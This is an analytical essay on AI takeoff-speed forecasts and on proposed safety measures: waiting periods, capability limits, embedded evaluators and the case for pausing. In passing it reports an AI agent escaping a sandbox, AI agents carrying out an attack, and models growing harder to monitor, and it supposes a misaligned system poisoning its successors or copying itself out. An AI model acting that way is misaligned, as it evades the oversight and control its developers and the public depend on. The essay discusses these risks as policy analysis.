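Kokotajlo has one of the better forecasting records. Astral Codex Ten describes his 2021 piece *What 2026 Looks Like* as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. Todd says events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, making it one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. This record is a reason to take Kokotajlo's dates seriously, particularly for measures like benchmarks and revenue.

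It is a weaker reason to trust his view of takeoff. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's one-year takeoff would last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. But this calculation assumes that every stage of the scenario slows by the same proportion. If AI research has a bottleneck that the scenario left out, benchmarks could stay on schedule until AI automates coding, and takeoff could still last ten years.

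The February score also combined very different results. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's contribution to the speed of research was only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted, while revenue was 80 percent. The high overall score came mostly from measures such as benchmarks and data centre construction. One of the forecasters replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction, which is good evidence that companies find AI useful. But revenue can grow quickly because customers want chatbots and coding tools, even if those tools do little to speed up AI research.

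By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Either the contribution rose extremely quickly in nine months, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong. AI's contribution is the most important number for takeoff speed, and it is much harder to measure than a test score or a company's sales.

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines, and that he didn't expect much evidence about takeoff within a year. No one has yet been able to score a forecast of takeoff. If a company gets a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and that AI still can't match the best biologists and lawyers two years later, the AI Futures Project will have been right about when takeoff would start but wrong about its speed.

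## Safety plans for a slow and for a fast takeoff

Companies and governments have to choose safety measures without knowing whether takeoff will last months or years. Each measure takes time to put in place and time to work. A measure that needs three years in total helps in a six-month takeoff only if someone starts it at least two and a half years before takeoff begins.

### Methods that need time during takeoff

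The 2023 case for arriving early relied on learning from gradual release, which works in cycles. A company releases a model, users find its faults, researchers work out the causes, and the company trains the next model differently. If a cycle takes six months, a three-year takeoff allows six of them and a six-month takeoff allows one. Even that one might not happen in public. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their research systems internally first, so a lot of automation could happen before outsiders see any of it.

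Using each model to help align the next can go faster because AI does much of the work, but people still need time to check it. Suppose a flaw takes two months to notice and a new model arrives every month. By the time anyone notices, the faulty model has helped to train two successors. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could also "poison" its successors on purpose. They allow that AI could speed up safety research too, which would help if it sped it up enough. Safety research may benefit less than other AI research, because a computer can easily measure how fast a training program runs but has more difficulty checking a claim that a model is honest.

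Laws written after warning signs take the most time. Legislators have to agree on what went wrong, pass a bill, and then wait for an agency to hire staff and write rules. Waiting lets them address harms that people have already seen. But Amodei thinks Congress can take several years to pass a law, which is longer than many forecasters now expect the takeoff to last.

How much time people need also depends on the danger. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and distribute a vaccine and inject it into one person after another. In computer security, attack and defence can both move at the speed of AI. A two-year takeoff might therefore be slow enough for software companies to keep up with new attacks but too fast for public health services.

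### What must be ready if takeoff lasts months

Chan and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Four measures would be especially hard to improvise.

The most basic measure is security. A company can slow down safely only if nobody can steal its model and keep developing it. The company also has to keep the model from copying itself to outside computers. Chan and colleagues suggest, among other measures, that governments require companies to run some automated research on networks with no outside connection. This makes research less convenient, so a company in a race has good reason to delay doing it. If Christiano is right that better security could take 6 to 12 months, a company that starts improving its security when takeoff begins could finish after takeoff is over.

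Companies and regulators also need to agree beforehand on the results that would make them stop, because a company about to overtake its rivals will easily find reasons to continue. Anthropic's policy contains a similar threshold, for AI progress at twice its earlier pace, which proved hard to apply in 2026. In August the estimates were too close to two to tell whether the company had crossed the threshold, and in November Anthropic declared it met because of what it expected from future models. Counting expected progress is sensible, since a threshold based only on past measurements will always trigger late, but outsiders can't check the decision without knowing what the company expects and why.

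Outside inspectors should be at work before an emergency begins. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 11 weeks of research. If a similar team started on the first day of a six-month takeoff, more than 40 percent of the takeoff would be over before the team finished. Inspectors who already knew the staff and the records could report a problem much sooner. Chan and colleagues point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has resident inspectors, and to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American banks.

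Inspectors can achieve little unless somebody has the legal power to act on what they find. Chan and colleagues suggest developing ways to pause particular AI research jobs in a data centre. In principle, this would let a government stop an automated research programme without shutting down the services that hospitals and businesses use. They also warn that a government could abuse a badly written law by slowing research at every company except one it favours. Courts and appeals would reduce that danger but take time, so legislators should decide how to balance speed against protection from abuse before they need to act quickly.

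| Measure | Takeoff lasting years | Takeoff lasting months | Useful in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual release | Allows several rounds of finding and fixing faults | Allows one round or none | No |
| Each model helps align the next | People can check the work between generations | May be the only research that is fast enough, but people have little time to check it | Partly |
| Laws written after warning signs | Can address harms that people have seen | Come too late | No |
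| Waits before a new model does AI research | Add little to the time available | Add weeks or months | Partly |
| Security against theft and escape | Protects a careful company's lead | Has to work from the first day | **Yes** |
| Stopping points agreed beforehand | Make it harder for companies to move their own limits | Save weeks of argument | **Yes** |
| Outside inspectors | Find risks that products don't reveal | May be the only outsiders to learn of a danger in time | **Yes** |
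| Legal power to block training or use | Lets officials enforce rules that legislators can still revise | Helps only if legislators have already granted it | **Yes** |
| Reports on how much research AI does | Help planners see that they have time | Give the earliest warning | **Yes** |
| Emergency plans and medical defences | Can improve with experience | Have to exist already | **Yes** |

Most measures that a fast takeoff requires are also useful in a slow one, but gradual release and laws passed late don't help much if takeoff is fast. Wrongly preparing for a fast takeoff also does less harm than wrongly expecting a slow one. A government that appoints inspectors before a slow takeoff has spent some money early and annoyed some companies, but one that waits may not get another chance to act if takeoff is fast.

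### Anthropic's plan

In September 2026 Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down quickly: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and AI agents had carried out an attack in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models are becoming harder to monitor, which is another reason for haste.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with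 authoritarian ones, especially China, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

The steps need not happen in this order, but the later ones depend on the first. A company that promises to go slowly gains a lot by breaking the promise if nobody can tell. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture as the company's embedded evaluators. The redactions in METR's November report suggest that even evaluators who can see a great deal may be unable to tell the public what persuaded them.

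Amodei's November essay turned the plan into five principles for a law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would have to test frontier models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
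- A speed limit would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- The government would pace the frontier, so that AI's abilities don't run ahead of the safeguards.

He also wants the government to be able to block releases, training and internal use if they pose an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. In June, he had asked for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The November principles cover the period before a product exists much more fully, which matters in a fast takeoff because the most dangerous model may be unreleased.

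The speed limit is the most unusual of the five. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models for dull jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, which he calls "full RSI", each model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding. It is hard to write a law that says which jobs on this spectrum a model may do. The speed limit avoids this problem by making a company wait before it uses its newest model for this research. People would have two or three months to test the model before it influenced the next one.

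To carry out the last principle, the government could either limit the computing power that companies use for AI research or block new models until their safeguards are good enough. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because it rewards safety work by letting a company that makes its model safe sooner train the next one sooner. Johnson reports that Amodei would let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause was necessary.

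Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project prefer limits on computing. The main advantage is that inspectors can count chips, while nobody can yet say with confidence that a very capable model is safe. Lifland thinks that, given the state of risk assessment, officials deciding whether to block a model can't avoid disputed judgements. He still wants them to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. But a limit on computing loosens as software improves. If AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do about twice as much research, so the regulator would have to keep lowering the limit.

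Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the law. He doesn't think liability is enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees on both points. A fast takeoff strengthens the case for rules in addition to liability, because a lawsuit comes after the harm and can last longer than the takeoff.

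### What Anthropic does already

Anthropic's own measures are weaker than the law Amodei proposes. The company promises to wait only 14 days before a new frontier model may work on its successors, which Amodei calls an experiment and a small first step. His wording doesn't rule out safety research during the wait, so alignment researchers could use the new model two weeks before capabilities researchers do. The boundary between safety and capabilities research will sometimes be unclear, since a tool that finds errors in training code helps both.

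The company has also imposed three separate delays, which are easy to confuse:

- It put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic delayed training mainly to allow time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. In Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei denies that a security incident, or credible worry about one, caused the delay. He says he would extend it if necessary. The pause in releases protects the public from misuse, but it has a drawback under the old theory of gradual release, because people outside the company learn nothing from a model they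 can't use.

Moving staff may matter more than any of these delays. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards before it began to move more than 100 others. A six-week delay is short, but these people may still be doing safety work a year from now instead of making models more capable.

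Critics have long accused Amodei of proposing rules that would protect Anthropic from competition. He replies in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that the company tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. His reply is fairly good for the waiting period, which would most disadvantage whichever company had the best model. It is weaker for inspections and audits, because a company that grew past the exemption would have to pay costs that Anthropic could easily afford.

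### OpenAI's limits on capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Brockman, came out on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. It proposes two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026), which could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that a company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its AI passes each new capability threshold.

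Altman and Brockman want limits even on perfectly aligned AI because, they say, something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If they are right, alignment research is not a complete safety plan. People might get everything they asked for from such a system and still be unable to understand its decisions or to change their minds later.

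The proposal restricts something different from Anthropic's. A waiting period limits how fast AI improves but lets it eventually reach any level, whereas under a capability limit, a company could reach the limit in a week and then have to stop. In a fast takeoff, a capability limit would give stronger protection if everyone obeyed it, because its effect doesn't depend on how many generations of AI fit into a month, but it would be much harder to define.

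OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. At each word, a model gives a probability to every possible next word. If the words that actually came next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin also reports that Pachocki had proposed it as a shared measure the week before and published OpenAI's results.

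One advantage of perplexity is that a company can calculate it with little compute for any model, including one it hasn't released. Companies would have to test their models on the same text and make sure none had seen it in training. A larger problem is that the score leaves out much of what makes AI dangerous. Reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model far more capable without making it better at predicting text, and a million copies working together have the same perplexity as one. The score also doesn't show how smart a model is "relative to people", so someone would still have to decide which score is too far beyond them.

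OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible start, because other safeguards become much weaker once nobody can see what a model is doing. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if one didn't. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little harsh, since OpenAI presents it as a starting point for shared standards, and companies need a common measure before they can agree on a limit. But until they set one, OpenAI would not be obliged to stop, whatever the measurements showed.

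OpenAI has stopped once without such a rule. Constantin reports that the company suspended work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had got out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. OpenAI says the pause had "a real competitive cost" and uses this to argue for shared rules, because without them a company that stops after an accident falls behind one that doesn't. Altman repeated the call for common limits in his December interview.

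### Visibility, steering and preparation

Chan and colleagues give the most detailed advice to governments. The first of its three parts is about visibility. They want companies to give governments and outside auditors standard reports on how far AI has automated research, how fast algorithms are improving, and how companies decide to give their internal systems more freedom. Current laws either don't properly cover AI that a company uses for its own research or don't specify what the company must report.

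Some of the reports would directly help answer the questions about speed. For example, researchers need to know how each company divides its spending among people, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers to estimate the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider requiring independent tests before a company uses a new system internally. They think the strictest rules are most justified for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or pass some meaningful threshold.

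The second part of Chan and colleagues' plan is steering. Governments could require strong monitoring before a company expands its automated research, or limit how much AI's abilities may increase within a given period. They could also use tax incentives, prizes, grants of computing power and promises to buy useful results to direct AI towards safety research and neglected diseases. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share reports of incidents, develop ways to verify agreements, and rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games. They also want each country to consider whether and how it would deter another from expanding automated AI research. A rival that misjudged this might take pre-emptive action for fear of falling permanently behind.

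The last part is preparation for the effects. Governments would write emergency plans for sudden job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. They would fund medical defences against biological attacks and learn to use AI safely in their own work so that officials could respond faster. Chan and colleagues also want protection against governments themselves. They suggest requiring government AI systems to obey the law, and giving citizens timely access to AI that can help them detect and contest unlawful uses.

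The paper's list is long and unranked, which is a problem for a government that may have only a year. The reporting requirements are a good place to start, because they would help officials decide how urgently they need the rest. But reporting alone doesn't protect anyone, and if a government waited for several quarters of data before preparing any powers to act, it could be too late to slow the takeoff.

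### How much time the delays would buy

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work. Forecasters have used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time his measures would provide.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Training delay of six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous abilities |
| Wait of 14 days throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks for top-expert AI and 37 days for superintelligence |
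| Wait of 60 to 90 days throughout takeoff | About 2 months for a superhuman AI researcher and 3.5 to 5 months for top-expert AI |
| Wait of 60 days throughout takeoff | 126 days for superintelligence |

The figures for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and the others are Lifland's medians. Lifland thinks his figure for the training delay is slightly too low. The figure is so small because Anthropic delayed only one large training run and continued its research. Whatever its researchers discover in those six weeks can go into the model when training begins.

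Similarly, a waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the previous model makes research twice as fast as people could manage alone, and the new one makes it three times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company makes 120 days' worth of progress instead of 180. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 60 days' worth in 20 days, so the wait delays it by only 20 days. If six generations of models each had the same advantage over the one before, the waits would delay the company by 120 days in total.

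Häggström's total of 84 days for Anthropic's 14-day waits assumed no progress during them. Gould and Bostock's more careful calculation gives 37 days, less than half of that, so it still supports his contempt for the measure. Even the 60-day wait would provide a delay of only about a third of a year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months for each model. Amodei's proposed agency could order waits that long, but the 60 to 90 days he suggests as a starting point would fall well short of his own aim.

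The estimates agree partly because they come from the same model, and Lifland describes his own as very uncertain. He also generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. If it didn't apply to small improvements, a company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of upgrades, each too small to count as "significantly" more capable.

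Lifland nevertheless welcomes the waiting period. He calls even the 14-day version "non-negligible" and thinks it is good practice for companies. Anthropic will find out which research slows down, how its staff try to get around the rule, and whether evaluators can detect violations. A legislature could use those lessons when writing a 60-day rule. Postponing dangerous abilities is also only part of the purpose of the training delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if those abilities arrive only two days later.

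### The case for stopping

Some critics think that even slowing down would be too risky. Häggström, who compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog, thinks the driver has to stop the car. Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. A former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them.

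Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help, so he thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slower development. Since the United States isn't many years ahead of China, it can't slow down for that long on its own. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, and would try to slow China down too.

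Amodei replies that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Häggström and Lifland reject the last reason most firmly. A pause of many years needlessly postpones cures for diseases if one more year of alignment work would make AI safe, but if it wouldn't, a slower approach to superintelligence mostly postpones the catastrophe.

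The objection that the United States could lose to China is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone. Even a 126-day delay is longer than the roughly three months by which the best downloadable Chinese model trails the best closed models sold to the public, though the lead in unreleased models is probably wider. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. His argument supports a wait of a few months much better than the extra year or two he hopes for. For a longer delay, he too would probably need China to slow down.

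The United States and China have taken small steps towards cooperation. Amodei praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help prevent misunderstandings, but it doesn't limit anyone's research. An agreement to slow down AI research would need inspectors or technical checks that both sides trusted, and Amodei treats verification as the hard part of his third step.

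Companies make a similar argument about their less careful rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but warned that if one company stopped, others would race ahead (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). Since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a company that stopped alone would probably delay dangerous AI by months at most. It would also lose money and influence it might have used to improve the others.

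Häggström thinks this gets the morality wrong. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. In a recent debate, he sides with those who want companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". They argue that one company's absence would gain a few months, and that governments might also take the danger much more seriously if Anthropic shut down its frontier research and said publicly that the work was too dangerous to continue. Nobody knows how likely that is. Scott Alexander opposes the idea, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have written against his arguments.

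Amodei thinks Anthropic can do more by staying in the race and setting an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This works better if Anthropic is ahead, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that other companies copy the racing as well as the safety practices, and that Anthropic's practices are still "woefully inadequate". Companies across the industry might follow Anthropic's example and adopt embedded evaluators within a year, but they are less likely to copy a pause, since a rival gains most from continuing when Anthropic has stopped.

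Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. This may be the strongest commitment in either essay, but he doesn't say what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion. If he named a test result that would, embedded evaluators could check for that result and report it.
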